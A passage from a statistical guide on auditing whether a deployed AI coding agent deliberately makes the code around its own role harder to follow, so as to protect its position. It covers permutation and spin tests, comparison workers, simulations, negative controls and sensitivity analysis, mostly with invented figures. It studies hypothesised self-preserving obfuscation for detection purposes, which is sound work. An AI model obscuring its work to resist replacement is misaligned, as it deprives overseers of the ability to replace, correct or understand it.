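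Rewiring doesn't change how many role components are opaque, so the test needs a statistic that depends on the links, such as the number of calls between role components and opaque components. If the real system has 90 such calls and the rewired ones average 60, the agent's role components are linked to opaque components more often than their number of connections would explain.

Rewiring has the same weakness as the Mantel test. Real calls mostly stay inside a directory, but rewired calls run across the whole system, so the patches disappear. A stricter version allows a swap only if A and C share a directory and B and D share a directory. This keeps the number of calls between every pair of directories. The review *Null models in network neuroscience* describes a range of null models, from liberal ones that keep few properties of a network to conservative ones that keep several. Keeping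 more properties reduces false alarms but leaves less to test.

The number of swaps also matters, because each rewired network starts as a copy of the real one. Barber and Ramdas prove that if the swaps bring the copies within a total variation distance ε of the null model, whatever the starting network, the false-positive rate is at most α + ε. As a practical check, the auditor can keep swapping until the statistic stops drifting, though this does not prove that ε is small.

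### Keeping the smoothness of a map

Brain researchers have probably done the most work on comparing two patchy patterns. A brain map gives a value, such as the thickness of the cortex, for each place on the brain's surface, and neighbouring places have similar values. Researchers want to know whether two maps, say of thickness and a receptor, resemble each other more than two unrelated smooth maps would.

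Their most popular answer is the spin test. It projects one map onto a sphere, rotates the sphere at random, and projects the result back onto the brain. Every patch keeps its size and shape but moves to a new location. Repeating this thousands of times shows how closely two unrelated maps tend to match when one has patches of the same size and shape as the original.

Markello and Misic compared such methods in 2021. Their companion site, *Spatial null models*, lists five ways of rotating a map divided into regions, three ways of generating artificial maps, and two naive methods that ignore location, including the free shuffle. They found that the naive methods consistently gave too many false positives and that the methods that account for location were more conservative. *Null map performance*, part of the documentation for the brain-mapping toolbox NiSpace, follows their procedure. Its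 simulations pair smooth random maps with no true correlation, so any p-value below 0.05 is a false positive.

Researchers also can't treat the number of regions in a brain map as the sample size. *Transcriptional and cellular signatures of cortical morphometric remodelling in chronic pain* explains that this number is arbitrary, because it depends on how finely researchers divide the brain, and that the regions are not independent. The number of components in an audit is arbitrary for the same reason, and the components are not independent either.

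Even the spin test is imperfect. In *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) generated 1,000 random maps at each of six levels of smoothness and tested every map against the other 999. The average false-positive rate was 5% at every level for maps on a sphere, but it rose with smoothness for maps on a folded brain surface. Projecting the folded surface onto a sphere changes the distances between places, so the rotated maps no longer have quite the same patches as the original.

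Bazinet and colleagues then scored each rotation by how well it preserved distances and discarded the worst. The false-positive rate returned to 5% once they had removed about 77.5% of the rotations. Removing more pushed the rate below 5%, perhaps because the remaining rotations were too similar to the original map, which makes real effects easier to miss. They warn that the 77.5% figure may not hold elsewhere.

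Software has no sphere to rotate. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* had the same difficulty with animal brains and used artificial maps instead. *Recommendations for spatial nulls*, also from Markello and Misic's site, favours a rotation method for maps divided into regions, which is no help without a sphere. One of the methods that generate artificial maps, which Burt and colleagues published in 2020, could work for an audit like this:

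1. Subtract the baseline prediction from each component's opacity score, which leaves the part that the confounds don't explain.
2. Define a distance between components, such as the number of steps between them in the directory tree.
3. Plot how the typical difference between two components' remaining scores grows with distance. This curve is called a variogram.
4. Shuffle the remaining scores across the system, smooth them by averaging each with its neighbours, and add random noise until the new variogram matches the real one.
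5. Add up the artificial scores at the role components, whose labels stay in place, and repeat from step 4.

The mixture in step 4 is

artificial score = √|β| × smoothed score + √|α| × noise

where the method picks α and β to give the closest match. A large β produces broad patches and a large α produces speckle.

Unlike whole-group shuffles, this method handles patches with no clear borders. But it assumes that resemblance fades with distance in the same way everywhere, and software easily breaks that assumption. A template copied into ten distant directories makes ten distant components alike. Patches may also be stronger where the agent wrote the code than where people did, and there is a hint of this in Russo's results on waiting times. A single variogram for the whole system would then make the artificial patches too weak in the agent's part, where most role components are, and the p-value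 would again be too small. The auditor should at least plot separate curves for components written mostly by the agent and those written mostly by people. If the curves differ clearly, a whole-group shuffle is the safer choice, even though its smallest possible p-value is higher.

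## Comparison groups for the agent's work

The auditor can compare workers instead of components when an agent adds opacity evenly to everything it touches, or when almost no other components resemble the role components. For example, if the task script scores 90 for opacity, the auditor asks what it would have scored if a staff member or another agent had done the same work.

Nobody can observe that score directly. The auditor can estimate it from similar work by other people or agents, or pay for second versions of a sample of components. Second versions cost far more, but they do exactly the same job as the originals.

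### Who else could have done the work

Human maintainers are the obvious comparison, because an organisation that drops its agent may go back to using people. This comparison shows whether the agent leaves code harder to follow than people would, but any difference also reflects the other ways the agent and people differ. An agent may comment more, guard against errors that can't happen, or use a style that staff read slowly because it is unfamiliar. People also have jobs to protect, and if the staff who wrote the old billing code kept their own parts obscure, the agent's work would look clear by comparison.

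Comparing the agent with another vendor's agent controls for habits that agents share. The other agent also does not benefit from a task script that only the deployed agent can read. But each vendor's model has its own style, which alone could explain a raw difference in opacity between the two agents. The comparison can also hide directed opacity if training has taught both agents to write obscure code in components of this kind.

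An earlier model from the same vendor will often be closer in style to the current agent, so comparing the two mostly isolates what changed between versions. The comparison is useful when an organisation switched models on a known date and kept everything else the same. Organisations rarely do this, because they tend to rewrite an agent's instructions when they switch, and in SlopCodeBench a change of instructions alone more than halved one model's structural erosion. The newer model also inherits the code that the older one wrote. If both versions have the same tendency to protect their position, the difference between them will be close to zero.

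Finally, the auditor can compare the agent with itself, using work that has no bearing on its position. This holds style fixed, but the two kinds of work may not be equally easy to write clearly. If the agent's other job is a website's search page, for example, task scripts may be harder for anyone to write clearly than search pages. A better approach is for the auditor to give the agent the specification of its own task script in a test environment and tell it that a rival vendor's agent will use the result. The agent might, however, recognise the test and write more carefully than usual.

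The closest published studies ignore role and compare agents' work with people's in general.

### The same task from two histories

Pan and colleagues made the most careful of these comparisons with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 maintenance episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode consists of three changes that developers made to a repository, in their original order. In one episode, the agent first has to let a library read a software patch from a string, and later has to make another part of the library accept strings too. The agent gets a short instruction for each task and never sees the tests used to evaluate its work.

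The agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once from the code the developers had written by then and once from the code it wrote itself in the earlier tasks. The instruction, model and tests are the same both times, and the agent remembers nothing between tasks. The difference in success therefore measures how much building on its own code, instead of the developers', lowers the agent's success. Before using an episode, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes and checked that the tests from earlier tasks still passed, except where developers had deliberately changed the behaviour.

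They ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, on two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of results. The table gives the success rate from the agent's history minus the rate from the developers' history, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
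| Inherited agent code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Inherited agent code passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| As above, and the new task is not already done | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

Agents' solve rate on new tasks was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own work, and it was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

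Once the inherited code passed its earlier tests, there was no longer a clear disadvantage. The two figures used to summarise this result, −5.6 and +2.7, come from different columns. Within each column, the change is from −5.6 to −1.1 and from −14.0 to +2.7. Neither of the later figures differs clearly from zero, but a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points remains possible on the narrower measure.

Most of the harm therefore came from bugs that the agents left behind. In the patch library, the agent split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so its first change failed the hidden tests. In the next task, it found its own faulty logic and copied it. Where the inherited code already failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of attempts ended with every test passing.

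The result for code that passes its tests is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent's own work determines which pairs are in that group. This is the post-treatment problem again. The comparison leaves out two thirds of the pairs, and if tangled code is also more likely to be faulty, those pairs include the most tangled code.

A problem can also go unnoticed for a while because the tests pass. In another episode, an agent was asked to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer had fixed the problem for the whole module, but the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the project included code that relied on the wider fix, and eight of ten tests failed.

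Pan and colleagues also checked whether six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its cognitive complexity, predicted when the agent would fail starting from that change but succeed starting from the developers' code. None did, but there were only 36 such failures, and the interval for complexity was wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

The main limit for an audit is that SWE-Maintain measures difficulty for agents, not people. In every run, the same system continues its own work, so an agent that wrote code only it could understand would show no disadvantage, even though it would be very hard to replace.

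A fuller design would vary who takes over the code as well as who wrote it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent solves 55% of tasks whether it starts from the developers' code or the agent's, while programmers solve 60% from the developers' code and 45% from the agent's. The programmers' 15-point loss would be the important result, but SWE-Maintain would show no loss because it tests only agents as successors.

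The agents also had no position to protect in these repositories, so the study concerns undirected opacity. The projects were small, with a median of about 1,700 lines, and half of the developers' changes touched 17 lines or fewer, so the effects could be quite different over a year of work on a billing system.

### How much vendors differ

Normal variation between vendors matters a great deal when an auditor compares one agent with another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five vendors' agents with 4,027 by people. All came from public GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, between December 2024 and July 2025. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents had also worked.

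| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed | Median share of comment lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | 52 | 0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 | 0% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 | 0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 | 6.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 | 4.2% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 | 7.6% |

Projects reverted Codex's work significantly less often than people's, and Devin's significantly more often. No other agent differed significantly from people. An auditor who used Codex as the benchmark for Devin would therefore find a large excess of reverts, but nothing in the data connects that excess with either agent's position.

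Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code, with a median depth of four levels compared with three for the others. Its pull requests were also many times longer. Kraishan warns that size and quality are confounded here, and that tasks were not randomly assigned to the agents. Claude Code may have received bigger tasks.

The matching covers the repository and the period but not the task. The reverts aren't matched even by repository. The 810 shared repositories contain 9,750 agent pull requests in total, but the revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756. Many of those must come from projects that supplied no human work for comparison, and some projects may revert less than others regardless of who writes the code. Agarwal and colleagues removed fixed differences between projects by following the same repositories before and after adoption.

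Kraishan also repeats the mistake of dividing by length in one measure, which takes the number of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and divides it by the number of lines the pull request changed. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. The difference was negligible before the division, but Claude Code's pull requests were about ten times as long, which is enough to produce nearly the whole gap.

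Vendors have replaced these models since July 2025, so the rankings are out of date. The study is still a useful warning that two agents can differ a lot in ordinary style, so an auditor needs more evidence than a difference between them.

### Honest and deliberate complexity in earnings calls

Accounting researchers have faced a similar problem with companies' quarterly earnings calls, in which managers present results and then answer questions from security analysts, who study the company for investors. A manager who uses long, difficult sentences may be hiding a bad quarter or explaining a complicated business. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate the two by using the analysts as a comparison group, since they discuss the same business on the same call and want the information disclosed.

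They measured complexity with the Gunning Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables)

Sentences that average 20 words, with 15% long words, score 0.4 × (20 + 15) = 14. They then fitted this regression, separately for the presentation and the answers:

Fog(manager) = b₀ + b₁ × Fog(analysts) + business factors + residual

The 12 business factors include the company's size, debt, research spending, acquisitions and restructuring charges. Bushee and colleagues treated the complexity predicted by the regression as what the business requires, and the residual as obfuscation. If a manager's answers score 16 for complexity and the regression predicts 13, the remaining 3 points count as obfuscation. In an audit, the agent would correspond to the manager, the comparison worker to the analysts, and the confounds to the business factors.

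A residual doesn't prove intent, so Bushee and colleagues looked for an outcome that the two parts should affect in opposite ways. They chose information asymmetry, which is high when some investors know much more than others. They measured it by illiquidity, or how far a share's price moves for a given amount of trading. Useful detail should reduce the asymmetry and obfuscation should increase it, and the two estimated parts were associated with illiquidity in these directions. Total Fog had no consistent association with illiquidity, which was higher when the presentation was complex but lower when the answers were complex.

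The opposite signs are fairly good evidence. Leakage can't easily explain them, because any obfuscation that leaked into the information part would have moved the two estimates closer together. The results also held up in placebo tests that used random days without a call, the dates of other calls, or another company's language. According to Arnold's (2018) summary for practitioners, *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, the study covered 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011 and linked obfuscation to a fall in liquidity of as much as 12%.

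An auditor could validate a residual similarly, by checking whether components with a large residual take outsiders, but not the agent, longer to change. Complexity that the job requires should slow both.

The method's weakness is that it leaves most of the variation in the residual. Huang and Bushee (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, fitted the same regression to 71,648 calls from 2006 to 2016. It explained 7.3% of the variation in the presentations and 20.5% in the answers. The method therefore counts the remaining 92.7% and 79.5% as obfuscation, including personal speaking habits, transcript errors and chance.

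The residual carries some information. Huang and Bushee found that earnings growth tended to be lower after calls with more estimated obfuscation and higher after calls with more estimated information. But a measure can predict an outcome even if most of its variation is noise. An auditor who treated the size of such a residual as the amount of directed opacity would greatly overstate that opacity.

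The comparison group isn't fully independent either. Huang and Bushee assume that managers who want to inform will encourage analysts to ask complex questions. If so, managers partly control the benchmark. A Chicago Booth article reports K. Suslava's finding that analysts soften their questions with euphemisms, hoping to get an answer. Staff whose code has to read an agent's strange formats are just as dependent on the agent, so their work is a poor benchmark for plain writing.

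### A missing explanation for readability

Loughran and McDonald (2021), in *Textual Analysis in Finance*, doubt that researchers know what readability scores measure. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, give a reason for this doubt. Studies of company reports usually delete the numbers before analysing the text, but writers tend to use shorter, plainer words around numbers. A report with few numbers will therefore score as hard to read, whatever its author intended.

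The study covered the section where managers discuss the year's results in 77,144 annual reports from 1994 to 2017. The correlation between the Fog index and the share of numbers in the text was −0.446, stronger than any other correlation with Fog that the study reports.

They then repeated a well-known 2008 analysis, which found that less profitable companies write less readable reports. Adding the share of numbers to the regression raised the explained variation in Fog from 22% to 33% and greatly weakened the link with profit, which was no longer significant in some versions. The link also disappeared in about 20,000 older quarterly reports. A second established finding, that more analysts follow companies with less readable reports, was no longer significant in either set.

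Siano and Wysocki show that much of what looks like a choice of style can come from one feature of the content that an analysis leaves out. They studied written reports and did not repeat the earnings-call decomposition, so their result doesn't refute it.

It is also unclear whether adjusting for numbers is right. A manager might leave figures out to hide a bad year, and the omission would then be part of the obfuscation. Adjusting for numbers would hide that part, as adjusting for any mediator would. Siano and Wysocki leave the cause open, but they found a similar pattern in 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles that were not about company earnings, where sentences without numbers scored almost 4 Fog points higher than sentences with them. Journalists don't have poor results of their own to hide in such articles, so at least part of the link between numbers and Fog scores probably comes from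 how people write about figures.

Role components tend to contain prompts and long lists of tool definitions, which some metrics score as complex no matter who wrote them. An auditor may not think to adjust for this. Comparing a component with a second version written by a programmer would remove the effect of the definitions, because both versions would need them.

### Combining role and worker

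The strongest design combines both comparisons by testing whether the gap in opacity between role components and others is larger in the agent's work than in someone else's. This controls for each worker's general style, which affects all their components, and for the difficulty of each kind of component, which affects all workers.

Suppose an auditor picks 40 role components and 60 others with similar exposure, usage and criticality, and has other workers produce their own versions. These are the average opacity scores, all invented:

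| Who wrote the version | Role components | Other components | Gap | Agent's gap minus this gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent | 70 | 45 | 25 | |
| Human maintainers | 58 | 40 | 18 | 7 |
| Another vendor's agent | 68 | 46 | 22 | 3 |
| The deployed agent, told that a rival will use the components | 69 | 45 | 24 | 1 |

The comparison with human maintainers is

(70 − 45) − (58 − 40) = 25 − 18 = 7

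People's versions of the role components are 18 points more opaque than their versions of the others, so that much of the gap seems to come from the work itself. The agent's versions of the other components are 5 points more opaque than people's, which is its general style. Neither explains the remaining 7 points. This is difference-in-differences, the calculation from the adoption study, with role in place of time. As a regression:

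opacity = 40 + 18 × role + 5 × agent + 7 × role × agent + error

Role is 1 for role components and agent is 1 for the agent's versions. The last coefficient is the one to test.

To test it, the auditor subtracts the human version's score from the agent's for each component. These differences average 12 for role components and 5 for the others. The auditor can then put them into the stratified shuffle in place of the opacity scores. If they have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the 7-point contrast is

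15 × √(1/40 + 1/60) = 3.1

and the contrast is 2.3 standard errors above zero. If the components come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the standard error rises to about 4.5 and the contrast is only 1.5 standard errors above zero.

The calculation assumes that, without directed opacity, the agent's style would add the same number of points to both kinds of component. Style might instead raise opacity by the same percentage in both. The agent's versions of the other components are 12.5% more opaque than people's, and adding 12.5% to 58 gives about 65, which would leave an excess of under 5 points instead of 7. The auditor should choose between points and percentages in advance, because the data in the table fit either assumption. The two-hour limit on the timed task can also hide an effect at the top of the scale.

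The human versions need the same history as the agent's. A script that a programmer writes in one go will be cleaner than one that has been through 300 patches, so the programmer should start from the same early version and carry out the same requests in order, as the agents did in SWE-Maintain. Doing this for 100 components would take a huge amount of work, including about 200 hours for the timed tasks alone.

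Using code that staff already maintain takes much less work but can badly distort the result, because staff may have kept only the role components they could still follow. If those average 50 instead of 58, the human gap falls from 18 to 10 and the contrast rises from 7 to 15, even though the agent's code is the same.

Agents can repeat a year of requests far more easily than people can. In the table, the other vendor's agent has a gap of 22, so only 3 of the 7 points are particular to the deployed agent. The other 4 may arise because agents in general write this kind of code less clearly than people do, or because training has given both agents the same bad habit.

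When the deployed agent believes that a rival will use the components, its gap barely changes, from 25 to 24. This is evidence that the agent isn't writing obscurely to protect its own job. It is weaker evidence against a habit learned in training, because an agent that learned to write obscure task scripts might do so no matter whose tasks the scripts hand out.

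## Checking the test and reading its result

The tests so far have given p-values of about 0.006, 0.04 and 0.07 for the same 32 opaque role components, depending on what each test allowed for. Before relying on any of them, an auditor should find out how often the procedure flags a system without directed opacity, and how often it misses directed opacity. For both checks, the auditor has to create data with a known answer.

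### Simulating a system with nothing to find

To check for false positives, the auditor invents opacity scores that depend only on the confounds:

1. Fit the baseline to the components that are not role components, so that any real directed opacity stays out of the simulation.
2. Keep each component's exposure, usage, criticality, directory and role label, but replace its opacity with a random draw from the baseline. A component with a 25% chance of being opaque is then opaque in about a quarter of the simulated systems.
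3. Run the whole procedure on the invented scores, including the grouping into strata, the baseline and the shuffle.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the p-values below 0.05.

If the procedure works, about 5% of the p-values will be below 0.05. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of that share is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069, so a share from roughly 3.6% to 6.4% is consistent with 5%. *Information Set Emulation* (2026), which tests causal methods on invented patients, also uses 1,000 runs and gives the same standard error for a rate of 95%. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found that 93 did not mention this kind of error.

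A test that counts opaque components will usually have a false-positive rate slightly below 5%, because the count can only change by whole numbers. In the exposure-only test, the p-value drops from about 0.07 with 29 opaque role components to about 0.03 with 30. A low rate for this reason is harmless, but a rate of 10% means that something is wrong with the procedure.

The simulation has to reproduce the flaws in the real system's data. If the auditor draws scores from three exposure levels and then tests within the same three levels, the test is almost certain to pass. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* lists, among other pitfalls, failing to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. The auditor should therefore generate opacity from exact change counts and true usage, but give the test only the broad levels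 and faulty logs that a real analyst would have.

Two faults from earlier examples show how much this matters. In one, most role components in the high-exposure stratum are in its busier half, where opacity is more common. In the other, the components in each directory resemble one another, and the auditor shuffles labels freely. A normal approximation gives these false-positive rates:

| Fault in the test | False-positive rate |
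|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Exposure differs within a stratum | 17% |
| Components resemble their neighbours | 13% |
| Both | 26% |

An auditor who finds a rate of 26% should narrow the strata, shuffle whole directories, and test the new procedure on the same 1,000 invented systems. Reusing them keeps chance differences between systems out of the comparison. Some runs may fail, for example because a regression has no solution. The auditor should count these failures and save the state of the random-number generator before each run, so that they can repeat a failed run and find the cause.

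The auditor can also check the real data. After the baseline is subtracted, the opacity that remains among non-role components should be unrelated to exposure. Chaibub Neto and colleagues ran similar checks on their Parkinson's detection program, with age as the confounder. Matching people by age passed the checks. Weighting them passed the checks for a linear relation, but a curved relation with age remained. Regressing age out of the sensor measurements, the method most like subtracting a baseline, did not stop the program from learning people's ages.

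### Planting opacity to measure power

To measure power, the auditor copies the system, makes some role components in the copy harder to read and runs the test again. A programmer might replace a clear role component's variable names with single letters, delete its comments and spread its code over six files, without changing what the code does. Someone who doesn't know about the changes then repeats the timed task.

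It takes much less work to change only the scores, by marking some clear role components as opaque in each simulated system. This tests the statistics but assumes that the timed task would have detected the opacity. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortcut in epidemiology. Researchers take an outcome that a drug does not affect and add cases until the drug appears to double the risk. They must assume that the added cases have the same measurement error as the original ones.

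In the exposure-only test, an excess must be larger than 1.645 × 2.83 = 4.65 components for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If similar directories raise the standard deviation to 4.2, the excess must be larger than 6.9. The normal approximation then gives the following power:

| Role components made opaque | Average excess | Power if components are independent | Power if directories are similar |
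|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 41% | 25% |
| 12 | 8 | 88% | 60% |

The auditor has to make 12 role components opaque to create an excess of 8, because the baseline includes those components and rises by about 4. Power is also slightly lower because the count can only be a whole number. With independent components, the test needs at least 30 opaque role components to reach significance, which reduces the power from 41% to about 33% and from 88% to about 83%.

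High power means little if the false-positive rate is also high, since a test that always reported an effect would have 100% power. Berrett and colleagues checked both for their conditional permutation test. They plotted the false-positive rate as their model of the confounds became gradually less accurate, and the power as a real effect became gradually stronger, averaging over 1,000 trials. An auditor's report could include the same two graphs.

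If the power is too low, the auditor can score more components or keep more detail in the scores. Chiu and Kang (2025) show in *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* that tests using every level of a treatment and an outcome can have more power than tests that reduce them to two levels. Similarly, a test on the full timings would probably detect smaller effects than a test on a count of opaque components.

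### Negative controls

A simulation contains only the confounds the auditor thought of. To look for others, the auditor can use a negative control, a comparison that a hidden confound can affect but directed opacity cannot. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a closely related method, the placebo test, which is common in political science and economics.

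Bots and colleagues give two conditions for a control meant to detect bias. It must have no causal link with the variable of interest, and it must share the sources of bias the researcher is worried about. Audits can use two kinds of control.

A negative-control check replaces the opacity score with an outcome the agent could not have affected, such as a component's opacity in the month before the agent arrived. If the role components were already well above their baseline that month, the agent did not cause that excess. The check works only for components that existed then, and only if the baseline does not already adjust for earlier opacity.

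The auditor can rerun the test with a negative-control label in place of the role label. For example, the auditor could label the components that would have to change if the company switched to another payment provider, leaving out any that are also role components. Like the agent's role components, these hold credentials and exchange data in special formats, but obscuring them would not help keep the agent in its job. Suppose the baseline predicts that 12 of 40 such components are opaque and the auditor finds 18, an excess of about two standard deviations. Code that connects to an outside system may then be hard to follow in general, which could explain some or all of the excess opacity around the agent's role.

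Subtracting the control's excess of 6 from the agent's excess of 7.75 would be wrong. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a hidden factor need not bias the two comparisons by the same amount, or even in the same direction. A control can also show an excess for a reason unrelated to the agent's role.

Finding no excess in a control is only mildly reassuring, because two biases may have cancelled out or the control may cover too few components to reveal a bias. Even a control with plenty of data can miss a bias that is small there but much larger in the main comparison. The auditor should state in advance what would count as no excess and why the control should share the suspected bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the bias should be shared.

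Controls can also reveal whether raters examine role components more closely than other components. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) explains that such a control must share whatever determines how thoroughly people look for the real outcome. An auditor could add the same small mistake, such as a misleading comment, to random samples of role components and of other components. If the raters report it more often in role components, their opacity ratings probably have the same bias.

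With enough controls, the auditor can recalculate the p-value. Bots and colleagues describe fitting a normal distribution to the results of many negative controls and comparing the real result with that distribution rather than the theoretical one. As a simplified example, suppose 50 control labels give excesses that average 0.6 standard deviations above zero, with a spread of 1.4. The agent's excess of 2.7 standard deviations is then (2.7 − 0.6) / 1.4 = 1.5 times the spread above the control average, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.07. The original study used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another, and few organisations could find that many suitable labels. The method also makes real effects easier to miss, and it doesn't correct the bias in the main comparison if the controls don't share that bias.

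### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

The auditor can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, usually with a method from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Under the ordinary shuffle, two components with the same measured confounds have the same odds of being role components. Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter, Γ (gamma), limits how far a hidden factor can change those odds. If Γ = 1.5, one component's odds can be up to 1.5 times the other's.

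Chiu and Kang describe how to find the largest p-value that a given Γ allows. In the running example, the worst case is a hidden factor that matches opacity perfectly, so that every opaque component has Γ times the odds of being a role component that a clear one has. The expected number of opaque role components then rises by roughly

variance × ln Γ

The variance is 2.83², or about 8.0, and ln 1.5 is 0.405, so with Γ = 1.5 the expected count rises by about 3.2, from 24.25 to 27.5. Finding 32 is then much less surprising:

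| Γ | Expected count in the worst case | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24.3 | 0.006 |
| 1.2 | 25.7 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 27.5 | 0.09 |
| 2.0 | 30.0 | 0.30 |

These are approximations, but Chiu and Kang's R package, sensitivityIxJ, computes such p-values exactly for tables divided into strata. Rosenbaum's method treats the labels as random and the scores as fixed. *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (2024) shows that the same procedure also applies when researchers think of the test as permuting outcomes.

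The result stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.4. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023), such a value is a 95% lower confidence limit for the largest hidden bias in the data, assuming there is no real effect. So if the agent's role has no effect on opacity, hidden bias probably changes the odds by a factor of at least 1.4 somewhere in the system.

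Criticality helps in judging that, because adding it to the test raised the expected count by 3.6, slightly more than a hidden factor with Γ = 1.5 can. If the auditor had never measured criticality, omitting it would have been enough to produce the significant result, as would omitting any other confound of similar importance. With criticality in the test, the p-value is 0.07, so there is no longer a significant result to explain.

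Compared with published results, a Γ of 1.4 is towards the fragile end. Duan, Engelman and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, studied sleep problems and mental decline. Their result held up to a Γ of 1.8 for men, which they call moderate, and up to 1.6 for carriers of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* reports values from 1.43, for buying a pastry with a breakfast drink, to 7.22, for buying a condiment with lunch. *Causal inferences and real-world evidence*, which compares two prostate cancer drugs, reports an average of only 1.14. Its researchers advised caution but still judged the bias to be small, partly because their placebo tests gave good results.

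Γ describes a worst case, and few real factors match opacity perfectly. Duan and colleagues use a formula that divides Γ between a hidden factor's link with treatment, Λ, and its link with the outcome, Δ:

Γ = (Λ × Δ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

If Λ = 2 and Δ = 4, then Γ = 9/6 = 1.5, so a hidden factor that doubles the odds of being a role component and quadruples the odds of being opaque is about as serious as the worst case with Γ = 1.5. The formula has been applied to matched groups of people, so it is only a rough guide for strata.

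An auditor who suspects a particular factor may be able to run the test where that factor hardly varies. Duan and colleagues give the example of stress, which could distort the link between sleep and mental decline. If nearly all the women in a study had the same level of stress, stress could barely distort the result for women. Similarly, an auditor who suspects rushed deadlines could repeat the test using only components the agent built in months without deadlines.

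### How often a positive result is right

A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of positive results are right. That share also depends on how common directed opacity is. Suppose 1 deployment in 100 has it, and auditors test 10,000 deployments with a power of 60%, the figure for an excess of 8 when directories are similar:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
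|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 11% |
| 30% | 60 of 100 | 2,970 of 9,900 | 2% |

With the two faults in the earlier simulation, the false-positive rate was already 26%, so the second row is not far-fetched.

The base rate of directed opacity is unknown because no published study has measured it. If it were 1 in 10 and the test had a false-positive rate of 5%, a positive result would be right about 57% of the time. An auditor should therefore report the probability that the agent's opacity is directed under several base rates, not as a single figure.

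With a base rate of 1 in 100, tightening the threshold to 1% raises the probability that a positive result is right from 11% to about 25%, but power falls from 60% to about 33%. If a second test has the same error rates as the original test and its errors are independent, two positive results raise the probability from 11% to about 59%. Scoring the same components with another metric would not be an independent test, because a missed confound would probably affect both results.

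### Testing many agents or metrics

If an organisation tests 20 agents, none of which produces directed opacity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing one agent on 20 metrics carries a similar risk, or a smaller one if the metrics tend to agree.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the running example's 0.006 would no longer be significant. The auditor would also need at least 400 shuffles, and preferably several thousand, to get a p-value that small.

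This correction is stricter than necessary when the metrics overlap. The auditor can instead apply the same shuffles to all 20 metrics, express each metric's excess in standard deviations, and keep only the largest excess from each shuffle. Comparing the largest real excess with those maximums gives the p-value. If all 20 metrics measure nearly the same thing, this method's correction is slight.

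For a few groups of components, the auditor can use closed testing, which Duan and colleagues apply to subgroups of patients. If the groups are task scripts, prompts and credentials, the test must reject several null hypotheses at 5% before the auditor can conclude that the excess is in the task scripts. It must reject the null for the task scripts alone, for the task scripts combined with each of the other two groups, and for all three groups together. This keeps the chance of making any false claim at or below 5%.

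These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test, including unreported ones, so trying 20 metrics and reporting one counts as 20 tests.

### What a positive result leaves open

Even a well-checked positive result has several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed confound | Code that connects to outside systems is hard to follow, whoever writes it | Components that depend on the payment provider show a similar excess |
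| Task assignment by managers | Managers built the agent's job around parts that nobody had documented | Those parts were above their baseline before the agent arrived |
| Coding habits | The agent always writes long, repetitive prompts | Its prompts for unrelated jobs are just as hard to follow |
| Side effect of training | Training favoured habits that had kept earlier versions in use | The same model shows an excess in other organisations, whether or not it knows of a plan to replace it |
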